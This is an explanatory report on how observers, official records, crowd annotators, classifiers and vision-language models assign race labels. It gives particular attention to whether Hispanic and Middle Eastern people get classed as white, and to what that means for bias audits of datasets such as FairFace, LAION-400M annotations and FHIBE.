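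In the study, investigators were 22% less likely than relatives to call someone Hispanic across all deaths. The figures for deaths from drugs (24%) and injuries (20%) were similar, so they don't show that either cause affected the label. Both differences were statistically significant, probably because these causes of death were common.

Even white and Black labels can be less reliable than the veterans' records suggest. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) reports that child protection investigators' classifications differed from self-reported race for 8 to 9% of Black and white children.

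Court records show the lowest agreement with how people identify. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, linked court and prison records from 2000 to 2019 to census and Social Security data, which mostly contain what people or their families reported. Courts had recorded only 15 to 16% of Hispanics as Hispanic, compared with 67% for prisons. Both had recorded well over 90% of white and Black people as such, and the most common error in both was to record a Hispanic person as white.

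Police and court records can miss five Hispanic people out of six even if officers and clerks would recognise them as Hispanic. Finlay and colleagues interviewed people who manage these records and found that courts usually copy a person's race from the police report of the arrest. Court staff have little reason to correct it, because using race in a case could be illegal and a correction requires formal paperwork. Prisons interview new inmates and have a reason to record race accurately, since they use it to keep rival gangs apart. Some agencies have no way to record Hispanic origin, including 6 of the 23 state prison systems whose categories the researchers list. In those states, the records have a category mismatch regardless of what the officers saw.

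Errors in the other direction were rare here, as in New Mexico. More than 94% of the people an agency recorded as Hispanic were also Hispanic in the census data. An auditor who uses such files can mostly trust the Hispanic label where it appears, but can't assume that people without it are not Hispanic.

### Why the rates differ so much

In Feliciano's *Shades of Race* (2016), 29 students at a Californian university judged the race of 4,676 people from their photographs on the dating site Match.com, with at least seven students judging each person. Feliciano then assigned each dater the race that at least 60% of the observers had chosen. This classification matched self-identification for 98% of the daters who identified only as Black and 93% of those who identified only as white. Among those who identified only as Latino, observers classed about 81% as Latino and 5% as white, and agreed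 too little to classify most of the rest.

| Study | Who judged, and on what basis | Hispanics classed as Hispanic | Hispanics classed as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The person's own belief about other people in general | 63.0% | 26.8% |
| Zajdel and colleagues | A prisoner's own belief about other people | 37.3% | 7.2% |
| Sohn and colleagues | Hospital staff who dealt with the patient | 83.0% | 12.4% |
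| Appel and colleagues | Investigators at the scene of a death | 74.4% | Not given separately |
| Feliciano | Most of a panel of students, from photographs | About 81% | 5% |
| Finlay and colleagues, prisons | Prison records, often after an interview | 67% | The most common error |
| Finlay and colleagues, courts | Court records, usually copied from the police | 15–16% | The most common error |

Averaging these rates or picking one as the true rate of disagreement makes no sense, because the studies differ in what the observer could see, which answers were available, and who counted as Hispanic.

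Much of the gap between 5% and 26.8% probably comes from how each study defined the group. Match.com listed Latino and white side by side and let people tick both. Daters who ticked both were not counted in the Latino-only group, and observers classed 22% of them as white and only 48% as Latino. The phone survey put everyone who said yes to the Hispanic question into a single group, including people who would have ticked both boxes on the dating site.

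The answer options probably explain the odd result in prisons, where only 37.3% of Latinos thought others would describe them as Latino. Another 49.1% were counted as multiracial, a category the phone survey did not offer. Prisoners were asked "do you think they would describe you as" followed by a category, so a man who expected some people to say Latino and others to say white could presumably agree to both and be counted as multiracial. The format also affected other groups, with 10.7% of white prisoners and 16.0% of Black prisoners counted as multiracial. Prison life may also change what people have in mind when they think about "other people". Staff place inmates in racial groups that control much of their daily lives, and the staff's decision stands even when an inmate disagrees.

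The available cues matter most for Hispanics, because a surname is often more informative than a face. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011), observers judged the race of 1,919 orthodontic patients in Albuquerque from their photographs, names and addresses, and noted which cues they had used. For patients they judged to be Hispanic, pairs of observers agreed more reliably on the usefulness of the name than on that of any other cue. They agreed reliably on the usefulness of skin colour only for patients they judged to be white.

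Even with names to help, when one observer chose Hispanic, the other chose European American 12% of the time. These were the easier cases, in which both observers chose a single race. When at least one chose more than one race, overall agreement fell to 66%. The patients' own answers were not on file, so the study measures only whether observers agree with one another.

Observers who had been told to ignore names and text classified the daters' photographs mainly by skin colour. With other features held constant, they were 34 percentage points less likely to class a dater with medium skin as white than one with light skin, and 24 points more likely to class them as Latino. More than 90% of the daters who identified as white looked white to most observers, but Feliciano estimates a probability of only 63% for those with medium skin. Full lips and kinky or braided hair also made observers less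 likely to class a dater as white, while nose shape had no effect.

### Middle Eastern or white

The studies above can't show how often others see MENA people as white, because the categories they use for self-identified race include most MENA people under white. In the 2004 survey, 1.6% of white respondents said that others saw them as something else. Some of these respondents may have been MENA, but the published figures don't report MENA respondents separately.

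Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022) ran two experiments on this question in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived*. In the first, people classified ten profiles of fictional individuals as MENA, white or Black. A computer randomly varied the profile's name, religion, language, occupation, skin colour and family ancestry, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail affected the answers on average. The respondents were 421 non-Hispanic white Americans and two groups of about 330 MENA Americans each.

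Ancestry had the largest effect. White respondents were 36 percentage points more likely to choose MENA when the family background was Lebanese and Syrian than when it was fully European, and MENA respondents in the main sample were 51 points more likely. Common MENA names and languages added 5 to 20 points, and being Muslim rather than Protestant added 8 to 11. The same cues made respondents less likely to choose white.

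White respondents associated MENA only with medium skin, while MENA respondents associated it with both light and medium skin. A light-skinned Egyptian American could therefore look typically MENA to other MENA people but white to white people.

These results show which cues make people more or less likely to judge someone as white. They do not measure how often such judgments differ from self-identification in everyday life, where observers rarely have a written description of a person's grandparents. A landlord who reads the name Rima Haddad on a rental application has one of the strong cues, but a passer-by who sees only her face does not. Respondents also had only three categories to choose from, none of them Hispanic, although strangers sometimes take MENA people for Hispanic, as in Rima's case.

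The second experiment tested self-identification among the MENA respondents only. Half got a race question modelled on the 2020 census, without a MENA box. The other half got a version that added a MENA box and moved Lebanese and Egyptian there from the examples under white. Everyone could tick more than one box. In the main sample, 80% of the people without a MENA box chose white. With the box, 11% chose only white, 59% only MENA, and 27% both.

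The size of that change is partly due to how the researchers recruited respondents. The main sample came from an online panel whose members had already described their ethnicity as Middle Eastern, so it left out people of MENA descent who think of themselves simply as white. The researchers avoided this problem in the other MENA sample by asking where people's grandparents were born. The MENA box made white-only answers much less common in that sample too, though the answers varied more. All the samples were convenience samples of people who take online surveys, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as estimates for MENA Americans as a whole. The direction of the effect seems reliable, since it matches the Census Bureau's research on a MENA box.

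The answers also depended on family history and religion. With both samples combined and a MENA box on the form, 5% of the children of immigrants chose white alone, compared with 25% of people whose families had been in the country longer. The figure was 6% for Muslims and 25% for Christians. Maghbouleh and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary because the subgroups are small. If these differences hold up, volunteers from a long-established Lebanese Christian community would be much more likely to call themselves white than recent graduates whose parents came from Yemen. An older form would put both groups in the same category.

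### The observer's own background

An observer's own race probably affects how they classify others. Psychologists have proposed two opposite effects. People may leave doubtful cases out of their own group to protect its boundary, or they may include more people because they know a wider range of faces from that group. According to Feliciano, a 2002 study by David Harris supported the second idea. White, Asian and multiracial observers in that study were more likely than others to place a photograph in their own group, although Harris had deliberately picked photographs that were hard to classify.

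With the dating photographs, Feliciano found that white observers were no more likely than others to classify people as white, and Latino observers were no more likely to classify people as Latino. But the more Black observers a photograph had, the less often the panel classified the person as white and the more often it reached no clear result. The estimated share of photographs classified as mixed or ambiguous rose from about 8% with no Black observers to 19% with 60% Black observers. The observers' race did not affect whom the panel classified as Black.

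The observers' gender seemed to matter more. Feliciano estimated that a panel of women would class a typical dater as white with a probability of 34% and as Latino with a probability of 20%. For a panel of men, the probabilities were 18% and 45%. This large gap may not be reliable. Only five of the 29 observers were men, and at least seven observers classified each photograph, so no panel consisted only of men. The estimates for men are therefore extrapolated beyond the data, and one or two men who classified people unusually could have produced much of the gap. Feliciano also advises caution because there were so few observers, all from one campus.

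The Albuquerque study's test for differences between observers appears unable to detect any. Edgar and colleagues compared how their eight observers used the racial categories and got a p-value of 1.00, meaning no sign of a difference. But the test appears to use each observer's average share across the five categories, which is always 20% because the shares add up to 100%. The raw figures vary a good deal. One observer chose European American for 91% of patients and another for 45%, though they looked at different batches of patients, which may explain part of the gap. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of an observer's race, because seven of the eight identified as European American and the eighth as both African American and European American.

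Finlay and colleagues cite co-author Elizabeth Luh's work on highway searches, in which non-white state troopers recorded motorists' race more accurately than white troopers did. They also mention accusations that some police agencies have deliberately misreported race to hide racial profiling. An officer who searches a Hispanic driver and records "white" may therefore have recognized the driver as Hispanic.

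## How annotators and AI models assign race to images

Most large face datasets come from photographs on the web, so the researchers who build them don't know how the people in the pictures identify. A few datasets include self-identified race. For the rest, researchers pay annotators to choose a race for each face or have an AI model choose one.

Researchers usually start by choosing a list of categories, then gather photographs, show them to annotators and settle the disagreements. Many then train a classifier, a program that assigns a category to a new image, and use it to label far more images than people could. A face on the border of the "white" category can change category or drop out of the data at any of these steps.

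### Seven categories

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes a dataset of 108,501 face images with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. Researchers still use it widely to test AI systems and to train new classifiers. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the Census Bureau's terms and made three changes. They treated Latino as a race that an annotator can judge from a face, not as an ethnicity. They separated groups that they thought looked "clearly distinct", including Middle Eastern people. They also dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few in their photographs. The resulting seven groups are White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian.

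FairFace has separate Latino and Middle Eastern classes, so its "White" is narrower than the "White" of the 1997 census definition. By definition it is close to the 2024 standard, in which White covers only European origins. But the annotators didn't know anyone's origins, so the class contains people who look European to them, wherever their families came from. Tomás, the light-skinned Cuban American from the earlier example, would almost certainly be labeled White, although the census doesn't count him as non-Hispanic white. Rima, the Lebanese American, could be labeled White, Middle Eastern or Latino.

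### Which faces get in

Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their images from a public collection of Flickr photographs. They first labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs. Then they adjusted how many images they took from each country, and stopped taking images from the US and Europe once they had enough White faces. If Rima had been photographed in Ohio, her picture could therefore have entered the dataset only in the early stages, while pictures of people in Lebanon could have entered at any time. The Middle Eastern class probably includes few Middle Eastern Americans, which is a drawback for auditing American systems.

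Some earlier datasets came from web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy". Kärkkäinen and Joo warned that such searches may return only stereotypical faces, so they chose a random start instead.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a much larger project that returned to keywords. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image generators and other AI models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues set out to label the perceived race of everyone who appeared in it at a large enough size. They found training examples for each racial category by searching the captions for related countries and terms, which ties each label to some information besides appearance. But the search would miss Rima's photograph as a possible Middle Eastern example if its caption were "our new sales manager", and it might well select a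 photograph of a man in a headscarf if the caption named Dubai or Qatar.

### Three workers and a vote

For FairFace, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, chose a race for each face. If at least two agreed, their choice became the label. If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to another three workers and discarded it if the new group didn't agree either.

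Suppose half of all strangers would call Rima white from her photograph, 30% would call her Middle Eastern and 20% Latino. If a share p of strangers would choose a category, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen workers pick it is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the second round adds a little to each figure. The last column of the table uses a stricter rule, where a face gets a label only if all three workers agree in a single round.

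| | Strangers who would choose it | Chance of this label, majority vote | Chance of this label, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 59.0% | 12.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 30% | 25.5% | 2.7% |
| Latino | 20% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| No label | – | 3.2% | 84.0% |

The majority vote nearly always gives Rima a label, and it picks the most common label somewhat more often than individual strangers do. If the dataset stores only the winning label, a user can't tell her from a woman every worker called white. Feliciano's study of dating photographs handled this better by keeping "no clear result" as an outcome.

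After the vote, Kärkkäinen and Joo still considered the labels noisy. They trained a model on them, ran it on the same images, and checked by hand every face for which the model and the workers disagreed. This catches many careless mistakes, but it also rechecks unusual faces more often than typical ones. If the workers had labelled Rima Middle Eastern and the model predicted White, someone would have looked again, but not if both had chosen White. The check probably made the labels more uniform, but whether it made them more accurate depends on what the label is supposed to record. When they published the dataset at a conference in 2021, they added that annotators' subjectivity was a potential drawback.

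### Fewer categories

Another way to reduce disagreement is to offer fewer choices. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) examined whether GANs, a type of image generator, reproduce the racial mix of their training photographs. To get consistent labels, they merged FairFace's seven classes into three: Black, white, and "Non-Black or Non-white". Latino and Middle Eastern faces went into the third class. Workers could also answer that they couldn't tell.

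Even with the shorter list, new workers matched the FairFace labels for only 76% of 1,000 faces. Merging classes removes disagreements such as those between East Asian and Southeast Asian, but not disagreements about whether someone is white. With the proportions in the table, half of strangers would call Rima white and the other half would put her in the third class. Maluleke and colleagues found that workers seldom confused Black and white faces with each other, and their main comparisons used only those two classes. That choice was sensible for their question, but it means their results don't cover most of the people whose classification is in doubt.

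Sources disagree about which category included Middle Eastern people before they had a separate one. Maluleke and colleagues describe Middle Eastern as one of four groups that FairFace split off from Asian, but Kärkkäinen and Joo's own table of face datasets lists it as a subdivision of White.

To screen out careless workers, Maluleke and colleagues hid ten test questions in each batch, repeated them, and rejected the batch unless the worker got at least eight right and answered at least eight consistently. They chose test images that were "adequately obvious", which is fair to the workers but doesn't show how they label ambiguous faces. They also collected no information about the workers' backgrounds, which may affect where they draw the line between racial categories.

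### What kappa measures

Researchers who report how far annotators agree usually correct for luck, since two people who pick labels at random will sometimes pick the same one. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each uses each category. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups. Its observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a face, averaged over all faces, and its chance agreement comes from how often the whole group uses each category.

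Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Suppose two annotators sort 100 faces into white and not white, and agree on 80. If each calls half of the faces white, they would agree on half by chance, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each calls 80 of the faces white, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to about 0.38, even though the annotators still agree on 80 faces. Kappas from samples with different racial mixes are therefore hard to compare.

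### Four datasets, four versions of white

Researchers can also use kappa to compare whole datasets. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each of four face datasets, including FairFace, using the categories Black, white, Asian and South Asian. Each classifier learned something close to its dataset's rules for assigning race, so they could give all four classifiers the same face and see whether each assigned it the same race.

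Each classifier matched 81% to 93% of the labels on unfamiliar faces from its own dataset, and an average of 72% to 81% on the other three datasets. White was the least consistent category, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.78 for Black. The lowest score for any category in any dataset was 0.44, for FairFace's White faces. Khan and Fu used only about 72,000 of FairFace's images, so they presumably left out the Latino and Middle Eastern classes. If so, the classifiers disagreed this much about people whom FairFace's workers had labeled White rather than Latino or Middle Eastern.

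The classifiers' disagreement seems to have depended more on who was photographed than on bad lighting or an odd angle. In two datasets with many photographs of each person, the classifiers disagreed about some people across many of their photographs and hardly ever disagreed about others.

Khan and Fu also split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed more, on average, than classifiers trained on the four whole datasets, even though they learned from far fewer faces. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the datasets have conflicting rules for assigning race. That is plausible, but parts of one dataset also contain the same kinds of photographs, so classifiers trained on them could easily make the same mistakes on unfamiliar faces.

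The most striking results are for ethnic groups. Khan and Fu collected photographs by hand from pages about public figures, festivals and travel, and measured how far the four classifiers agreed on each group:

| Group | Faces | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
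| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

Sardinia is part of Italy, so Sardinians count as white under every version of the census definition. The classifiers had no Middle Eastern or Latino category, yet they still assigned different races to Sardinian faces. Doubt about who looks white therefore extends to groups whose official classification is undisputed.

If the classifiers called nearly every Icelandic face white, chance agreement would be close to 100%, and the usual Fleiss' kappa, calculated within the Icelandic sample alone, would be close to zero. The reported 0.94 must therefore come from a version that defines chance agreement differently. If chance agreement is one in four, 0.94 means that two classifiers agreed on about 95% of Icelandic faces, and 0.49 means about 62% of Sardinian ones. Someone who picks photographs by hand may pick people who look typical of their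 group. The samples are also small, but sample size is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between Icelanders and Sardinians.

### Agreement and accuracy

Khan and Fu argue that a high kappa can mean that datasets share a stereotype, although it is often taken as proof of good labels. Their example compares Gambians and Ethiopians. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so a dataset with many American photographs will contain many Black faces that resemble Gambians and few that resemble Ethiopians. Classifiers trained on such datasets will agree about who is Black when a face fits the pattern they all learned. Their agreement then reflects what the datasets have in common, including any group they all left out.

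Annotators could also agree on a wrong label at the boundary of the category "white". Three annotators who associated being Middle Eastern only with medium skin, as white Americans did in Maghbouleh and colleagues' experiment, would all label a light-skinned Egyptian American "White". This would count as perfect agreement in the kappa calculation, but all three labels would be wrong if the audit needs to know who is of Middle Eastern descent.

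There are two good replies to this argument. The first, which Khan and Fu accept in part, is that some agreement has an innocent cause. Blond hair is rare outside northern Europe, so it is strong evidence of where someone's family came from, and classifiers that use it aren't relying on a stereotype in any objectionable sense. The second is that for some audits the label should record a shared stereotype. An auditor who tests whether landlords' software penalises people who look Middle Eastern wants to know how ordinary observers see each face, mistakes included. Agreement among annotators is then good evidence if the annotators resemble those observers, though four classifiers trained on web photographs may not resemble them.

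### From labels to a classifier

People can label a hundred thousand faces, but labelling hundreds of millions requires a classifier. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained one on FairFace and tested it on about 21,000 new faces from Twitter, news sites and pictures of protests, which other Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. Averaged over the three sources, the classifier agreed with the workers on 92.8% of White faces, 74.2% of Middle Eastern faces and 24.7% of Latino faces. Agreement on Latino faces was highest for the Twitter images, at 30.5%.

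When Kärkkäinen and Joo increased the training set from 9,000 images to the full dataset, the match rose from 54% to 74% for Middle Eastern faces but fell slightly for Latino faces, from 28% to 25%. This suggests that FairFace's workers use "Middle Eastern" for a pattern that a classifier can learn, but that their use of "Latino" mostly does not follow such a pattern, which fits the wide range of ancestry among Latin Americans. The workers who labelled the new faces may also have applied the categories differently from those who labelled FairFace.

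Readers can easily miss this because a more prominent pair of figures looks much better. When tested on its own dataset, the classifier was right for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of non-White faces. That version of the test used only four groups, White, Black, Asian and Indian, to allow comparison with older datasets, and it left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

In all these tests, "right" means that the classifier's label matched the workers' label. Maluleke and colleagues trained their own classifier on FairFace's labels. It matched those labels for 84% of 1,000 faces, while new workers matched them for 76%. The researchers write that the classifier outperformed the people and suggest that human subjectivity may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the classifier was trained on tens of thousands of FairFace's labels and the new workers were not. It was better at predicting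 FairFace's labels, which is a different skill from judging how a face looks to most people.

### Keeping only the unanimous cases

Girrbach and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with AI models. Their software found 276.8 million outlines of people in LAION-400M, and about 200 million remained after they removed the smallest. They sampled 7 million images from the keyword searches and had three AI models that can answer questions about pictures choose a race for the person in each. They kept only the images on which all three models agreed. From these they drew 25,000 images for each of seven categories, plus 25,000 that all three models had labelled "unclear", and trained a classifier on them. They then used the classifier to label all 200 million people.

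Requiring unanimity is a reasonable way to remove careless errors, but it also removes people whose race looks ambiguous. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, three independent annotators would agree on Rima's race only 16% of the time, and when they did, they would say "White" in about 78% of cases. AI models learn from similar web data, so their answers are not independent, and they may agree more often than the table suggests. Because all three models must agree, few Middle Eastern faces will pass if one model hardly ever answers "Middle Eastern", however good the other two are.

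The classifier later has to label the people whom the filter removes. Rima, for example, may be missing from the training images, but she is still among the 200 million, and the classifier will not have seen many faces like hers. It can answer "unclear", as it did for more than half of the people it labelled. But its examples of "unclear" were pictures that all three models had labelled "unclear", often presumably because the face was hidden or blurred. That is different from a clearly visible face that people classify in different ways.

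The filter also makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. The classifier matched 87.4% of the labels in a test set, but that set came from the same unanimously labeled images. A fairer check compared the classifier with two human annotators on 648 images. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and was 0.654 between the two humans. If the labels were spread about evenly over the eight options, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the two humans agreed on roughly 70% of the images. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and also about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

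So the classifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective, and they say their labels describe appearance, not identity. But the study used only two annotators, and another pair might have agreed more or less. The agreement score of 0.654 may also be somewhat high for photographs in general, because the researchers used the classifier's own labels to choose the images. They note that other studies found lower agreement.

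Girrbach and colleagues also tried accepting a label only when the classifier was confident, which further raised the share of people labelled White. They didn't adopt this filter because it made no difference to their conclusions. Still, a filter that keeps only confident or unanimous labels removes more people from some groups than others, so it can change the racial mix of a dataset while making the remaining labels look more reliable.

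The project's main findings depend on these labels. For example, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected in images whose captions contained words for crimes, while people labelled White appeared 22% less often than expected. The classifier works on the whole outline of a person, so it may use clothing as well as the face. The finding therefore applies to people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern, and many Middle Eastern people without distinctive clothing may have been labelled White or unclear.

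### Newer AI models as annotators

An AI model that answers questions about images can also label race directly, without a special classifier. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, gave nine such models 1,988 faces from FairFace, with equal numbers from each of the seven groups, and asked for one of the seven labels. They ran the test twice, with a tight crop around the face and with a looser one that included more of the surroundings. These are the results for the four models with the best overall scores:

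| Model | White, tight / loose | Middle Eastern, tight / loose | Latino, tight / loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 82% / 80% | 45% / 58% | 50% / 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% / 84% | 49% / 54% | 21% / 39% |
| Dream-VL | 79% / 79% | 45% / 48% | 43% / 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% / 62% | 22% / 33% | 24% / 52% |

Each figure is the share of faces with that FairFace label that the model labeled the same way. All nine models are small and freely available. The leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable and may do better, but researchers who need millions of labels tend to choose small models to save money. Girrbach and colleagues used models related to two of those in the table.

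Showing more of the surroundings changed many answers. With the looser crop, LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised twice as many of the Latino faces but fewer of the White ones. The people were the same in both tests, so the model must have used something outside the face, such as clothing or background. This could help an audit of how people appear in daily life, but in an audit of face-matching software, which works from the face, it would add information irrelevant to the system being tested.

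Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out that FairFace's own labels record only perceived race, and that Latino faces are especially ambiguous. They argue that ambiguity can't explain all of the errors, because it should have led different models to make similar mistakes, but their mistakes differed. One model labelled 63% of the Latino faces East Asian, while another with the same training process and image-processing component but a different language model mostly chose Indian or White. This argument seems right, and it means that an auditor who switches AI annotators may get a differently composed group under the same name.

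With the tight crop, LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled 45% of the Middle Eastern faces and 37% of the Latino faces as White, more than it labelled correctly in either group. FairFace's groups were equal in size in this test, so fewer than half of the faces that the model labelled White had that label in FairFace. That share would be higher in a sample with the racial mix of the US, where the white group is much larger than the other two. But the Latino and Middle Eastern groups would shrink in any sample, because the model correctly labelled only about a quarter of the people in each.

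## How self-reports, official records and surnames supply race labels

Auditors who don't want annotators to guess race from photographs can ask people their race, copy a label from an official record, or calculate one from a name and address. These labels can still differ from the property the audit is testing. Many of them also follow the 1997 census definition, which classifies Middle Eastern people as white.

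### People who describe themselves

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs that Sony built for bias audits, uses ancestry reported by the people pictured rather than guesses or census categories. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to this use. Sony hired annotators for tasks such as outlining bodies and marking how a head was turned. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the project avoided having anyone label race or ethnicity.

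Self-reported labels don't have to follow the census. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, participants had to choose at least one region of the world, such as Africa, Asia or Europe, and could add sub-regions. There is no "white" option, and the nearest equivalent is the group that reported only European ancestry. Western Asia is a sub-region of Asia, so Rima, the Lebanese American from the earlier examples, would be in the Asian group.

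World regions also cause problems at this boundary. An auditor who wants a MENA group has to combine Western Asia with Northern Africa, a sub-region of Africa, and will miss anyone who skipped the optional question. The list also seems to follow the United Nations' regions, which put Iran in Southern Asia with India. Tomás, the light-skinned Cuban American, could choose the Caribbean, Southern Europe or both, and none of these answers would show that he considers himself Hispanic. Xiang and colleagues chose ancestry because it is more stable than racial categories, which vary by country. That choice suits a worldwide dataset, but it makes FHIBE less useful for testing discrimination that follows American categories.

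Xiang and colleagues used the photographs to test common models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. They compared the results across groups defined by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. Models tended to do best for people under 30, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry.

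Individual models often broke this pattern. The face detector MTCNN did worst for people who use he/him pronouns and have European ancestry and type IV skin, a brown tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Another detector, RetinaFace, did worst for people who use the same pronouns and have African ancestry and fair, type II skin. An audit with a single white category could miss the MTCNN result, because most people in that category have lighter skin. The group RetinaFace did worst on may include North Africans, whom the 1997 census definition counts as white.

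Disparities were much larger between groups defined by both ancestry and skin tone than between groups defined by only one of them. Xiang and colleagues point out that auditors often use skin tone as a substitute for race or ancestry, and this result is a good reason to be cautious about doing so. But some of the difference is probably due to chance. Each added attribute makes the groups smaller, and averages vary more in small groups, so the gap between the best and worst results widens. When Xiang and colleagues crossed pronouns, age, ancestry sub-region and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each.

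They also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what crimes the people in the photographs had committed. It gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry. The Asian group combines Lebanese, Indian and Japanese people, so this result can't show how much a stereotype about Middle Eastern people contributed. Girrbach and colleagues found that people labelled Middle Eastern appeared unusually often with captions about crime, which is a reason to check the sub-regions separately.

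FHIBE probably contains few of the Americans whose classification as white is in doubt. Only 6.0% of the images came from North America. As Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, the recruiters excluded residents of California, Texas, Illinois and Washington state, probably because of privacy laws there. California and Texas have the largest Hispanic populations in the US. The recruiters also excluded residents of countries under US sanctions, which at the time included Cuba, Iran and Syria, and required participants to pass a short English test. Sony accepted what participants reported about themselves because it had no way to check it.

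Meta's Casual Conversations datasets contain videos of people who agreed to take part, but no labels for race or ancestry. Participants gave their own age and gender, and annotators rated their skin tone. The first version has 3,011 people, all recorded in North America, and the second has 5,567, mostly recorded in Asia and Latin America. An auditor can use the videos to test whether software works less well on darker skin, but not to compare Hispanic or Middle Eastern people with other groups.

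Asking people their race is also expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept roughly a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to about $74 for each published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. Most auditors can't afford this, so they use labels that others have already collected.

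### Race in official records

In NIST's 2019 face recognition tests, the mugshots came with race codes that police had entered. The standard police list has codes for white, Black, Asian, American Indian and unknown, but none for Hispanic, so many of the people coded as white are probably Hispanic. The other photographs, from visa and immigration files, came with country of birth instead, which doesn't depend on how anyone sees the person.

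The two kinds of label produced different comparison groups. In the mugshots, false matches were most common among American Indians, and more common among Black and Asian people than among white people. In the other files, they were most common among people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. "White" in the mugshots means anyone the police recorded as W, while the nearest group in the other files is people from countries such as Poland. A ratio of Black to white error rates from the mugshots therefore isn't comparable with a ratio of Nigerian to Polish error rates, even for the same software.

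Country of birth works best as a race label where most people have similar ancestry. It would work poorly for Americans, because Rima, who was born in Ohio, would get the same label as a Norwegian American or a Black American born there.

Employment records mix self-identified and observed race. Private employers with at least 100 workers must send an annual report, the EEO-1, to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The report counts workers by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. Under the EEOC's *2024 EEO-1 Component 1 Data Collection Instruction Booklet*, employers should first ask workers to identify themselves. If a worker declines, the employer may use other employment records or "observer identification", in which someone looks at the worker and picks a category.

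The report contains only totals, so a reader can't tell how each person's label was assigned. If a company lists 100 white technicians, 80 of them may have ticked a box and a manager may have classified the other 20 by sight. The share of labels assigned by sight has probably also changed over time. A notice in the Federal Register (2005) describes a 2003 EEOC proposal to "strongly encourage employers to use self-reporting rather than visual identification". A change in a company's figures around that time could come partly from a change in who supplied the labels.

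The categories follow the 1997 standard, except that Hispanic workers of any race form a single group. Employers would report Rima as white and Tomás as Hispanic. According to the booklet, these categories don't determine whom employment discrimination law protects.

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose a rule that would abolish the reports and the recordkeeping that goes with them. In its announcement, EEOC (2026), the agency estimates that they cost employers almost $275 million a year and argues that sorting workers by race without any allegation of discrimination conflicts with the legal requirement of colour-blind employment. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the vote was 2–1 and that the change could make it harder to protect workers from discrimination.

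The commission does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Until it does, the duty to file remains, as DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, told its members. But the EEO-1 covers only people a company already employs, and an auditor of hiring software also needs records about applicants. Separate federal guidelines on employee selection cover applicant records, and the July proposal did not change those guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the employee selection guidelines.

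Employers could still ask about race voluntarily. The employment law firm Littler notes that they may want to, because workers can continue to sue over policies that disadvantage a racial group. Fewer companies would probably ask without a federal form to fill in, and those that did could choose their own categories.

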